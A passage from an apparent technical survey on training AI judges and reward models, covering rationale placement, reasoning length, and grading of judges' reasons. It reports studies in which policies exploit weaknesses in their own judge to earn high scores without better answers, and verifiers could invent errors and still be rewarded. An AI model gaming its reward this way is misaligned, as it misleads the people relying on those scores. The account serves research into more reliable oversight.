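The generative judge's advantage on RM-Bench was concentrated in the Hard comparisons, where it led the scalar model by 14.3 percentage points. It already beat the scalar model on both outside benchmarks before reinforcement learning, so some of its resistance to style came from writing before scoring, not from what it learned from the labels. Rewarding verdicts evidently doesn't guarantee better judgment on other kinds of problem. Reinforcement learning raised the judge's RM-Bench average by 3.5 points but lowered its accuracy by 3.2 points on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of difficult reasoning problems. Accuracy fell in all five of that benchmark's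 subject areas, including Python programming, where it dropped from 56.9% to 50.0%, the same as chance.

The scalar model scored each response alone, while the other overseers saw the responses side by side, so some of the difference in results may come from being able to compare responses. Each result also comes from a single training run, so the gap between LatentRM and the simpler hybrid is too small to interpret, but both hybrids improved on the scalar model by a large margin.

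Lee and colleagues also found that when the written scores favored the wrong response, LatentRM's scalar model often ranked the responses correctly anyway. This is good for accuracy, but someone who read only the written evaluation would have expected the opposite verdict.

The comparisons in *Think-J* are less consistent. Huang and colleagues trained two base models on two preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench. When the judges learned by imitation, adding reasoning to the verdict raised scores by 2.7 and 20.2 points in two of the four cases, lowered them by 3.7 points in another, and made no difference in the last. The 20.2-point gain is little evidence that reasoning helps, because the judge without it scored well below the untrained model. Judges that were then trained on whether their verdicts were correct did best in all four cases, but their lead over a Bradley-Terry classifier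 ranged from 0.2 to 8.0 points. These figures are slightly inflated, because the researchers trained each judge in two ways and reported the better result.

Model size may explain some of this variation. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained verifiers to pick the one fully correct program from a list of two to five, with a reward of 1 for the right choice. Random guessing succeeds 32% of the time. The table shows average accuracy on four test sets. Its columns differ in reasoning style and in the maximum length allowed during training.

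| Model size | Short reasoning, up to 4,096 tokens | Long-form, up to 4,096 | Long-form, up to 8,192 | Long-form, up to 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 35.4% | 37.8% | 42.6% | 44.4% |
| 7 billion | 50.1% | 51.3% | 56.8% | 65.1% |
| 14 billion | 54.3% | 62.7% | 68.9% | 80.5% |

With the same limit on length, the long-form style added at most 2.4 points to the two smaller models and 8.4 points to the largest. It lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on adversarially altered programs from 52.2% to 44.0%. Raising the limit to 16,384 tokens helped every model, but the smallest gained little beyond 8,192. For the largest model, each training step cost about $37 at the highest limit, compared with $9 for short reasoning.

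This experiment compares short reasoning with long, because even the baseline wrote some reasoning before its choice. The long-form models also had an advantage, because their developers had already trained them to imitate the reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, while the baseline came from an ordinary instruction-following model. The results therefore show that larger verifiers make better use of long reasoning, but they don't show that rewarding correct verdicts is enough to produce it.

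Longer reasoning doesn't always help. In *OSReward*, it helped weak judges that had thought too little but did not improve the best ones. Xue and colleagues had a model quickly answer each question several times, and used long reasoning only when fewer than 80% of the answers agreed. About 58% of their benchmark samples didn't need long reasoning.

### Verdict first or critique first

If writing a critique improves the verdict, the order of the two should matter. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* compares three instructions to a judge that checks answers to medical and scientific questions against a rubric, one criterion at a time. The judge writes only a verdict, a critique and then a verdict, or a verdict and then a critique. Its scores are the rewards for training a policy model, which a stronger model grades after training.

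The comparison covered 16 settings, combining two policy models, two judges and four test sets. Counting ties, putting the verdict before the critique gave the best average result in 12 settings, and each of the other two formats was best in three. The 12 included all eight settings with the smaller judge, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. One suggested explanation is that when a weak judge writes its critique first, it may make a mistake that leads to the wrong verdict.

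The experiment varies the order of the output but doesn't train the judges, so it can't show what a judge would learn from labels that come before or after a rationale. Many of the differences are also small compared with the variation between repeated runs. For one policy trained with the smaller judge, the three formats scored 0.254, 0.260 and 0.261 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, while the standard deviation of the highest score was 0.010.

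A language model writes from left to right, so a critique written after a verdict can't change that verdict. Any real difference between verdicts given alone and verdicts followed by a critique must therefore come from the instruction to explain, which the model reads before it starts writing. The effect may be weaker in the larger judge, gpt-oss-20b, because it is a reasoning model and normally thinks before producing its visible answer.

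In seven of eight settings, critiques written after the verdict were also more consistent with it than critiques written before. This is to be expected, since the judge can fit the critique to a verdict it has already given. A consistency check would therefore favor critiques written after the verdict, even though they cannot have influenced it.

### When the judge trains another model

Serving as a reward is a harder test for a judge than a benchmark, because the policy keeps changing its responses to earn higher scores. Lee and colleagues trained policies with their overseers for 100 steps and had a stronger model compare the results, with a correction for length. The policy trained with LatentRM won 58.5% of comparisons against the one trained with the scalar model and 56.9% against the original, untrained policy. Training with the scalar model had apparently made the policy slightly worse.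 The LatentRM policy won only 51.5% against the one trained with the ordinary generative judge, so over this short run a judge that reasoned and learned only from rankings was almost as useful as the best design.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran much longer tests of up to 1,200 steps. They used a large reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold-standard judge. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen judges learned from its scores and then trained the policies. The gold-standard judge then scored the policies' responses to new prompts, which can show when a policy earns higher scores from its own judge without improving by the gold standard.

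The non-reasoning judges learned to output only the score. The main reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning and scores, then went through reinforcement learning with a reward for accurate scores. A third group learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

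| Judge | Agreement | Gold-standard scores of the policies it trained |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14 billion parameters | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| Non-reasoning, 14 billion, with rubrics from the gold-standard judge | 89.7 | Similar failure |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Similar failure |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Similar failure |
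| Reasoning, 4 billion, imitation first | 85.9 | Rose to high levels |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, imitation first | 89.3 | Rose to high levels |

In every row, the policies eventually earned high scores from their own judge. Their scores from the gold-standard judge depended on how the training judge had learned, and how often the two judges agreed did not predict those scores. The 4-billion-parameter judge that had imitated reasoning agreed with the gold-standard judge no more often than the 8-billion-parameter judge that had learned from scores alone, and less often than the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge. Yet only the policies trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge kept improving by the gold-standard judge's scores.

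Being able to write reasoning was therefore not enough, since judges that learned to reason only from a reward on the score failed in much the same way as judges that wrote no reasoning. That reward also gave judges little incentive to be precise. It divides the squared error by 81 and subtracts the result from 1, so a score that is off by three points out of nine still earns 0.89.

The length of the imitated reasoning also mattered. An 8-billion-parameter judge that copied brief reasoning, averaging 43 tokens, reached an agreement of only 79.9, and its policies declined more severely than those of a judge that copied about 200 tokens. Neither did as well as the judge that copied about 980 tokens. In a very small judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, even long reasoning only delayed the decline in its policies' scores.

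The policies had learned to exploit weaknesses that their own judge shared with the gold-standard judge and other language models, so their high scores did not mean that they wrote better answers. The experiment therefore measures how closely a small judge reproduces a large one, not how well either recognizes quality. The small judge picked up more of the large judge's behavior, including some unwanted behavior, by copying its reasoning than by copying its scores.

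The reasoning judges differed from other judges mainly because they had been trained to imitate another judge's written reasons. After this imitation stage, they still produced malformed output, such as endless repetition, 5–10% of the time. Reinforcement learning then reduced that to less than 1%, and Liu and colleagues found that most of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from better formatting.

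## Imitating written rationales and what the ablations show

Imitation trains a judge on every word of a rationale, but perhaps only some of those words improve its verdicts. To find out which ones, researchers run ablations, in which they remove or rearrange part of the training text, retrain the model and measure the change in accuracy. Most of these experiments use models that answer questions or classify text, so their results apply to overseers only by analogy.

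A training example can put the rationale, r, before the label, y, or after it. Either way, training minimizes the negative log-probability of the whole text given the input, x, but the loss splits up differently:

rationale first: −log p(r | x) − log p(y | x, r)

label first: −log p(y | x) − log p(r | x, y).

The first term of the label-first loss is the ordinary loss for training on the label alone. A model trained with the label-first loss gives its label before it writes any reasons, and a user can stop the output there. If accuracy still improves over training on the label alone, learning to write reasons must have improved the weights that also produce the label. In the rationale-first loss, the label follows a text that often reveals it. After "B has the wrong date, and that is decisive", predicting "A" is trivial. The model then learns very little from the label and has to learn how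 the summaries differ by predicting the words of the rationale.

Rationales might help for three main reasons. The model could learn to reason through the steps before it answers, in which case the rationale should work best before the label, and scrambling its words should remove the benefit. The rationale could instead be a richer training signal, because 35 words carry more information about an input than one letter does. It could then also help when it comes after the label. Or a few key words, such as "wrong date", could provide most of the benefit by linking the input to the label. If only those words matter, deleting the rest should do no harm.

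*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of this work. In 2018, a model trained on e-SNLI, a dataset of human-written explanations, learned to explain its labels after giving them, and its accuracy stayed about the same. Hase and Bansal reported in 2022 that retrieving explanations brought no improvement on three existing datasets. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) reports that they also found highlighted passages more useful than free text. The results that made rationales popular came in 2023 from distilling step-by-step, in which a large model writes rationales and a small one learns to produce the label and the rationale as separate tasks. With this method, a model with 770 million parameters outperformed one with 540 billion that had only a few examples in its prompt.

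### Scrambling, masking and trimming rationales

*Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2024) reports the ablations that best separate the three explanations. The researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model each training question with its correct answer and had it write a short rationale. They then fine-tuned three small models, GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, on three sets of multiple-choice questions. One question, from the QuaRel dataset, asks whether a nerd or a bodybuilder would probably pitch a baseball faster. The table shows GPT-2's accuracy in percent.

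| Training text | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 63.1 | 60.2 | 59.1 |
| Rationale, then label | 67.2 | 69.7 | 66.3 |
| Scrambled rationale, then label | 34.6 | 41.6 | 32.9 |
| Label, then rationale | 70.9 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Label, then scrambled rationale | 69.6 | 70.2 | 70.6 |
| Label, then 15 key tokens | 71.3 | 74.9 | 71.3 |
| Label, then the same 15 tokens, scrambled | 71.2 | 75.0 | 71.5 |
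| Label, then 15 words similar to the answer | 63.8 | 60.0 | 59.9 |

All three models did better with the rationale after the label than before it, on all three datasets. Scrambling a rationale that followed the label lowered performance by at most three percentage points, and the models still did better than with labels alone. The benefit therefore can't come from reasoning before the answer or from learning to write a coherent argument.

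Scrambling sharply lowered accuracy when the rationale came first, but this isn't good evidence that the models had been reasoning with the intact versions. GPT-2 scored 32.9% on QuaRel, where guessing between two options would give 50%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Similarly, when Wadhwa and colleagues replaced many of the words with a mask symbol, the rationale-first models often kept writing mask symbols until they reached the output limit.

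Masking up to about 20% of a rationale's words made little difference, whether the rationale came before or after the label. Beyond 40%, the rationale-first models declined quickly, and at 60% they did worse than models trained on labels alone. The label-first models kept some of their gain until more than 60% of the words were masked, then fell back to the label-only result. Extra length alone doesn't explain the gain. Placing meaningless tokens before the label helped GPT-2 somewhat, but the benefit leveled off at about 11 tokens and never matched that of a real rationale.

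The researchers found the key tokens using integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each part of a text contributes to a model's output. They kept the 15 highest-scoring tokens from rationales that averaged 36 tokens. For the baseball question, these included "bodybuilders", "more", "strength", "throw" and "faster". Training on these tokens worked about as well as training on full rationales. Words that people picked as important helped less, raising GPT-2's accuracy on QuaRel to 67.1%. Words that merely resembled the answer, chosen with an older system for measuring word similarity, barely helped. The useful words connect the question to the answer, as "strength" connects a bodybuilder to a fast pitch.

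These results strongly favor the key-word explanation for small models on short questions, but they are less informative about whether a rationale should come before the label. The Mistral model already had the answer when it wrote its rationales, and the one for the baseball question began "The answer is B because". A student that imitated this rationale before giving its label had to state an answer in the first few words, so it was not learning to reason its way to one.

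### Label-only training against rationale training

Later studies of larger models found that rationales can also do harm. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters on Chinese tasks such as reading comprehension and detecting an author's stance. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict from a person's health record whether they would develop Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia within five years. In both studies, the rationales were written by a model that was given the correct label.

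| Study and model size | Label only | Rationale, then label | Label, then rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, 0.5 billion parameters | 73.4% | 61.3% | 68.1% |
| Shi and colleagues, 7 billion | 88.5% | 80.0% | 84.4% |
| Shi and colleagues, 32 billion | 91.4% | 87.0% | 89.9% |
| Su and colleagues, 7 billion | 0.782 | 0.738 | 0.814 |
| Su and colleagues, 8 billion | 0.771 | 0.676 | 0.788 |

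The dementia results are ROC-AUC scores, which give the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random person who later develops dementia than to a random person who does not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

Putting the rationale first was the worst choice in every row. Putting it last lowered scores in the language understanding study but slightly raised them in the dementia study. *Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026) also found a benefit from putting it last. In its 2-billion-parameter model for answering questions about videos, rationales after the answer improved performance strongly, while rationales before it reduced performance.

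Shi and colleagues identified one cause of the losses. Ordinary training averages the loss over all tokens, so a long rationale can drown out the label. Shi and colleagues instead treated the label and the rationale as separate tasks and averaged the loss for each one separately:

loss = (average over label tokens) + (average over rationale tokens).

The label then counts as much as the whole rationale. This was the only method that consistently beat label-only training, by 3.6 points for the smallest model and by 0.3 and 0.4 points for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models. Training on the same two tasks with one shared average did worse than label-only training at all three sizes. But the weighting can't be the full explanation, because Wadhwa and colleagues got good results without adjusting it.

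The benefits were larger on tasks that the models had not seen in training. On reading comprehension, the smallest model scored 28.2% after label-only training on other tasks and 39.4% when that training also included separately weighted rationales. Larger models gained only modestly, and with 7 billion parameters the scores were 80.8% and 81.4%. Results on unseen tasks are probably the more relevant comparison for an overseer, which often has to judge kinds of response that its training data lacked.

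The dementia study gives the most detailed negative result. Su and colleagues tested 504 combinations of three training formats, three dataset sizes, four learning rates, two models and seven ways of generating the output. Label-only models had an average ROC-AUC of 0.734, compared with 0.604 for models that wrote a free-form rationale first and 0.592 for models that wrote a stepwise one. The best rationale-first configuration reached 0.698, below the label-only median of 0.755. More data didn't close the gap, as going from about 1,500 to 15,300 examples raised the label-only average by 0.065, the free-form average by 0.030 and the stepwise average by almost nothing.

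A clinical expert rated a sample of the rationales highly for accuracy and for keeping to the patient's record. Putting examples with similar rationales in an untrained model's prompt also raised the average ROC-AUC from 0.56 to 0.65. But a sensible medical explanation can be a poor guide to prediction. It might mention high blood pressure or diabetes, which are also common among people who never develop dementia. Among 853 people, the best label-only model raised 26 false alarms. The best model that wrote free-form rationales raised 86, often because it treated signs of general poor health as sufficient evidence.

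In training, the label also follows a rationale by a writer who knew the outcome, but in use it follows the model's own attempt, which may be wrong. *Implicit Reasoning for Large Language Model-based Generative Recommendation* (2026) shows how sensitive a model trained this way can be to flaws in the rationale. After rationale-first training, a product recommender included the right item in its top five suggestions 18.5% less often when five random words were removed from a correct rationale.

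Smaller comparisons don't settle when rationales help. In *Rationale-Guided Knowledge Distillation for Cross-Lingual Stance Detection* (2026), removing rationales from training lowered accuracy by about 1%. In *BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026), a study of detecting polarizing text, label-only training beat rationale training on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by an F1 score of 0.781 to 0.771, but rationale training led on the larger Mistral-Nemo by 0.810 to 0.802. A further stage of training on preference pairs reversed the Qwen result, raising the rationale-trained model to 0.789 and cutting the label-only model to 0.699. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) found that rationales helped considerably on some difficult tasks but helped less, or even distracted the model, on simpler ones. That fits many of these results, but it doesn't help a developer much in judging, before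 training, whether a task is difficult enough.

### Reasoning toward a known answer

When a model can't solve a training problem, developers sometimes show it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. If the final answer is correct, they add the reasoning to the training data. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that training on this reasoning can seriously damage a model.

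Researchers had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model solve 935 math problems twice, once without the answer and once with the answer and instructions to write reasoning that led to it. They kept only the problems where both solutions ended with the correct answer, then trained a separate copy of the model on each set of solutions. The original model scored 95.2% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

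| Test | Trained on reasoning written without the answer | Trained on reasoning written toward the answer | Loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school math | 95.4% | 90.5% | 4.9 |
| MATH-500, competition math | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| AIME, harder competition math | 71.7% | 44.4% | 27.2 |
| MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge | 54.8% | 54.0% | 0.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond, multiple-choice science | 37.6% | 40.2% | −2.6 |

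When the model was given the answer, it stated that answer within the first fifth of its reasoning 47% of the time, compared with 27% when it wasn't. The correctness check could not detect this problem, since every training solution had passed it. The copy of the model trained on these solutions also tended to state answers early on new problems, even though it hadn't been given the answers. It also failed more often to reach any answer within the length limit.

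Lee and colleagues then trained a model on only the 438 solutions that stated the answer early, and it scored 64.2% on MATH-500. Training on solutions to the same problems written without the answer gave 94.0%. Deleting the one line in each solution of the first set where the answer first appeared raised the score to 88.8%, so that line accounted for most of the gap.

Seeing the answer did much less harm than being told to argue for it. With the answer still visible, an instruction to derive the solution first and give the answer only at the end reduced the drop on MATH-500 from 16.2 points to 4.3. Two more neutral instructions reduced it to about one point.

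The differences on the multiple-choice tests were too small to distinguish from chance. Lee and colleagues suggest that selecting an option requires little derivation, but this is a weak test of that idea because it used the same math-trained models, and neither did better on these tests than the original. The results show that the damage did not spread to multiple-choice questions, but not that developers can safely train on multiple-choice rationales written toward a known answer.

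### Rationales written after the verdict

Annotators and large models often write the rationales used to train judges when the verdict is already known. Asking a large model to justify a known label is very similar to the procedure that damaged the math models.

Whether this matters may depend on whether the rationale comes before or after the label in the training text. The dementia rationales, written by someone who knew the label, lowered performance when placed before it but not after it. Su and colleagues point out that label-first training reproduces the order in which the rationale was written. A judge trained this way would learn to explain a verdict it had already given. But it would lose the chance to check a calculation or a date before deciding, and such checks had helped the verifiers of math solutions.

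It isn't clear whether judging is more like competition math or a multiple-choice test. A pairwise verdict is a choice between two options, and choosing the friendlier of two replies may need no derivation. Checking the bridge summaries does need one, because the judge has to count the words and compare the dates with the article. On MATH-500, the loss from answer-directed reasoning was zero for the easiest problems and about 20 points for the two hardest levels. By analogy, training on after-the-fact reasons would do little harm to a judge of tone but a lot to a judge of proofs or programs.

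One way to reduce the risk is to give the writer information that helps with the check without revealing the verdict. When Gemini wrote checks for the math verifiers, for example, it saw reference solutions but still had to decide whether each proposed solution was correct.

Rationales written for a known label have the advantage of nearly always supporting it. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) trained a model to judge how persuasive images are, using such rationales placed before the label. The model's rationales agreed with its decisions about 9 percentage points more often than the untrained model's did, and 7 points more often than those of a model rewarded only for correct decisions. This agreement makes a judge's output more coherent, but a judge can still argue coherently for the wrong verdict.

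### Shortcuts and distracting text

A rationale that identifies the decisive evidence might steer a model away from shortcuts. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested this in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, using human-written rationales placed after the label. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" often occur in contradictions, so a model can guess the label without comparing the sentences. The researchers measured accuracy on hard cases, where such cues point to the wrong label.

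With 1,000 training examples, rationales raised the accuracy of BART-large, a model with about 400 million parameters, from 73.8% to 75.9% on these cases. When the researchers paired each example with a rationale written for another example, accuracy fell to 71.3%. The content of the rationales therefore mattered, although the differences are not much larger than the variation between training runs.

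With far more data, rationales made several models rely on the cues more than label-only training did. BART-large was an exception, and results for the T5 models were mixed. This is a bad sign for overseers, which often learn from tens of thousands of examples. But the largest model in the study had only 774 million parameters, and within each family the larger models generally benefited more from rationales.

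A second task, answering commonsense questions, raises a possible problem for pairwise judging. Explaining why the correct answer was right improved BART-large's accuracy by 2.2 points, while explaining why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 4.1. A rationale for a preference pair often does both. But the explanations of wrong answers in this dataset were often little more than definitions. For a question about where to get a dog, one explanation just described a rug. A rationale that points out a wrong date in summary B is much more useful.

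Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, studied distracting text directly. Their two-stage models first selected part of a text as the rationale, then made a decision from that part alone. The researchers inserted misleading sentences, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a positive beer review. An ordinary model's accuracy on the beer reviews fell from 93.8% to 59.5%. One two-stage model's accuracy fell only from 95.4% to 89.7%, because it usually left the misleading sentence out of its selection. On hotel reviews, however, both two-stage models did worse than the ordinary one.

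These models had learned what to select without human help. Training on human-marked rationales did not make them more robust. The table shows results for one two-stage model on three question-answering and fact-checking datasets, using F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the others.

| Dataset | No human rationales, before → after distraction | Human rationales, before → after distraction |
|---|---|---|
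| FEVER | 87.8 → 82.6 | 90.2 → 81.4 |
| MultiRC | 65.4 → 63.6 | 68.7 → 63.7 |
| SQuAD | 77.1 → 56.5 | 86.5 → 56.5 |

Human rationales improved performance on the original texts, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers added a distracting sentence. The model with human rationales was better at finding relevant evidence but also more likely to select the distracting sentence. On MultiRC, it selected that sentence 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the model without human rationales.

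Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by inserting random Wikipedia sentences into the training data and training the model not to select them. On FEVER, this raised accuracy after distraction from 81.4% to 86.1%. The human rationales had marked what was relevant, but the model also needed examples of what to ignore. An overseer trained on rationales that mention only dates and facts may likewise still be influenced by length or tone.

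### Reasons in a safety classifier

The tests of position, scrambling and distraction, and the comparison of reasoning written with and without the answer, did not involve judges of model responses. Applying their results to overseers assumes that judging is similar enough to answering a question or classifying a text. Alderete and colleagues studied a closer case, a 400-million-parameter model that labels users' prompts as safe or unsafe. It evaluates prompts rather than responses, but it gives a verdict and a one-sentence reason, much as a small judge would.

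An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the reasons after seeing the correct labels. The researchers trained the classifier on 29,095 prompts, always with the verdict before the reasons, and then replaced the reasons with other text. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the classifier's accuracy on safe prompts and its accuracy on unsafe prompts. The last column shows results from a separate test on harmless prompts that look harmful.

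| Text after the verdict in training | Balanced accuracy | Harmless prompts flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 66.0% |
| The same sentence every time | 78.2% | 58.1% |
| A reason for another prompt, with any label | 80.3% | 44.3% |
| A reason for another prompt with the same label | 81.1% | 40.7% |
| The reason for this prompt | 82.7% | 29.1% |

The fixed sentence was as long as an average reason but didn't improve accuracy, so the gain did not come from length. Reasons for the right prompt worked best, which fits the finding that key words help by connecting an input to its label. But reasons for other prompts, which cannot make that connection, still gave about half the gain. The richer-signal explanation may account for this part. The classifier learned the fixed sentence within a few hundred steps and then stopped learning from it, while the varied reasons continued to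 affect its weights throughout training. That explanation doesn't account for why mismatched rationales lowered accuracy in the study by Ross and colleagues.

The drop in false alarms is the strongest support here for the idea that reasons discourage shortcuts. A classifier that reacts to alarming words will flag harmless prompts that contain them, and training on reasons cut these errors by more than half. The classifier also caught more of the toxic prompts, 88.4% rather than 81.8%, so it had not simply become more permissive. But the larger model that wrote the reasons flagged only 2–3% of the harmless prompts with no training on the task, so the small classifier had learned only part of what the larger model could do.

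The gain in accuracy from adding reasons may be smaller than it looks. Halving the learning rate for the verdict-only classifier raised its accuracy by 1.7 points, but Alderete and colleagues did not retrain the version with reasons at that rate. When they updated all the classifier's weights instead of using LoRA, adding reasons raised accuracy by only 1.3 points, from 81.3% to 82.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

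## Grading the reasons as well as the verdict

Imitation trains a judge to reproduce every word of a rationale, including the words that don't matter. In reinforcement learning, the judge can write its own reasons, and a meta-judge can grade their content. "B has the wrong date" and "the bridge did not close on 13 March" then earn the same credit because they identify the same error.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier of mathematical proofs on the quality of its reasons as well as its scores. The verifier lists a proof's errors and then scores the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, the reward depended only on how close that score came to an expert's, so the verifier could invent errors in a flawed proof and still receive the full reward. The researchers therefore had experts grade the verifier's error reports, trained a meta-judge on those grades, and multiplied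 the original reward by the meta-judge's grade. The average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the proof scores stayed as accurate as before. The improvement in the error reports may be smaller than it looks, because the verifier was trained on grades from the same meta-judge that measured the improvement.

### Matching reasons one by one

An expert can check whether a proof contains an error, but which of two chatbot responses is better depends partly on taste, so researchers usually compare a chat judge's reasons with reference reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, published in February 2026, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team took their references from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several annotators explain each preference in free text. They used GPT-5 to split the explanations into single points, merge duplicates and drop vague remarks. The resulting test set has 1,000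 response pairs, with three to seven points each.

The judge lists its reasons in order of importance. A meta-judge then scores each possible match from 0, for a point that the judge missed or stated only vaguely, to 1, for the same point with the same evidence. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one reference point, so a broad remark such as "B is inaccurate and badly written" can't count toward several. Reason agreement is the sum of the match scores divided by the number of reference points. For example, the reference for the bridge summaries might have two points, the wrong date and the excess length. If a judge finds the wrong date, it scores 1 on that point. If it also notes that B is longer than A, but not that B breaks the limit, it scores 0.25 on length, and its reason agreement is 0.63.

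For training, Wang and colleagues use a version of the match score that also depends on the order of the reasons:

match score = (1/n) Σ P(k) · m(k).

Here n is the number of reference points, m(k) is 1 if the judge's k-th reason matches a reference point and 0 if not, and P(k) is the share of the first k reasons that do. A judge that lists the date, then B's tone, then B's length scores (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. Putting tone first lowers the score to 0.58, and putting it last raises the score to 1, so an irrelevant reason at the end of the list does not lower the score. The reward is the match score if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

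Grading the reasons can distinguish between judges that give the same verdict. On the set of advertisements where OpenAI's o3-mini relied on the heading, the annotators had made four points, among them that the worse ads left out the product's name and exceeded 100 characters. The o3-mini judge matched none of these points. The larger o3 gave the same verdict, but it counted the characters, noticed the missing name and matched three.

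### Eight judgments under two rewards

Wang and colleagues trained their judges with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). As in the earlier example, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each judgment's reward. It then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that judgment.

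Suppose a judge writes eight judgments of the bridge summaries. It correctly picks A in six, but cites the date and the length in only two of those six. For simplicity, the match score here is either 1 or 0.

| Judgments | Verdict-only reward | Advantage | Gated reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pick A for the right reasons | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Four pick A for the wrong reasons | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
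| Two pick B | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −0.58 |

The average reward is 0.75 under the verdict-only reward and 0.25 under the gated reward, so called because each factor can block the other. The standard deviation is 0.43 in both cases. The verdict-only reward makes all six correct judgments more likely by the same amount. Four of the six have bad reasons, so most of the reinforcement goes to badly reasoned judgments. The gated reward makes only the two well-reasoned judgments more likely.

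The judge can also learn from the gated reward when all eight verdicts are correct, as long as the reasons differ in quality. But a correct verdict with bad reasons now earns the same reward as a wrong verdict. If none of the eight judgments had the right reasons, every reward would be zero and the judge would learn nothing from the pair, even about the verdict. Partial match scores make this less common.

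Giving partial credit for a correct verdict with bad reasons avoids the problem. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* gives 1 for a correct verdict and adds a bonus if the reasons match. With a bonus of 1, the advantages in the example would be +1.41 for the two well-reasoned judgments, zero for the four correct verdicts with bad reasons and −1.41 for the two wrong verdicts. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which trains a proof verifier against expert annotations, gives 0.5 for a poor match and zero only for a wrong verdict.

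### Reasons before and after training

Wang and colleagues trained two versions of each judge with the same data and settings but different rewards. The table shows reason agreement on HelpSteer3 and on a separate set of creative-writing pairs with different annotators.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Rewarded for the verdict | 0.21 | 0.17 |
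| Rewarded for verdict and reasons | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse, even though judges trained with and without graded reasons earned nearly the same reward for their verdicts as training went on. Grading the reasons improved them greatly on HelpSteer3, the source of the training data, but on creative writing it did little more than prevent the decline. The meta-judge in these tests, DeepSeek-R1, was not the one that supplied the training reward, so the judges had not simply learned to write reasons that the test meta-judge scored highly.

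DeepSeek-R1 also checked each reason for common flaws. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% after verdict-only training, which suggests that a verdict-only reward permits this flaw. With graded reasons, the share fell to 0.05%. That drop is harder to interpret, because GPT-5 was instructed to keep only points about problems and errors when it prepared the references. Praise could rarely match anything in them, so the reward favored dropping it even where it was deserved.

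The verdicts improved too. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons in knowledge, reasoning, math and code, the 14-billion-parameter judge scored 70.0% with the verdict-only reward and 79.1% with graded reasons. A 30-billion-parameter judge went from 75.7% to 82.0%. The gains on RM-Bench were smaller, at 3.1 and 2.2 points.

When only the reasons were rewarded, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted them. The reward for the reasons and the reward for the verdict therefore have to depend on each other. Even then, agreement with human reasons doesn't show that those reasons produced the verdict.

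Wang and colleagues call a correct verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but in AI safety that term usually refers to a model that pretends to share its developers' goals during training so that it can pursue its own later. Nothing in this experiment suggests that the judges had hidden goals or were trying to mislead anyone.

The researchers then used the two 30-billion-parameter judges to train policy models for 90 steps. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, the policy trained with the graded-reasons judge scored 69.1%, and the other policy scored 62.0%. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, and their confidence intervals overlapped.

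### Spurious correctness and policy quality

R-Align, also from February 2026, uses a stricter pass-or-fail test. The meta-judge identifies the decisive factors in a reference rationale and checks whether the judge named them. If the reference cites a calculation error and the judge cites poor tone, the judgment fails. Spurious correctness is the share of correct verdicts that fail this test.

Lai and colleagues trained Qwen judges of two sizes, then used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The table gives label accuracy and spurious correctness on HelpSteer3. Its last three columns show the policy's average scores on five tests whose answers can be checked mechanically (math, science, code and precise instructions), on three chat tests graded by language models, and on all eight.

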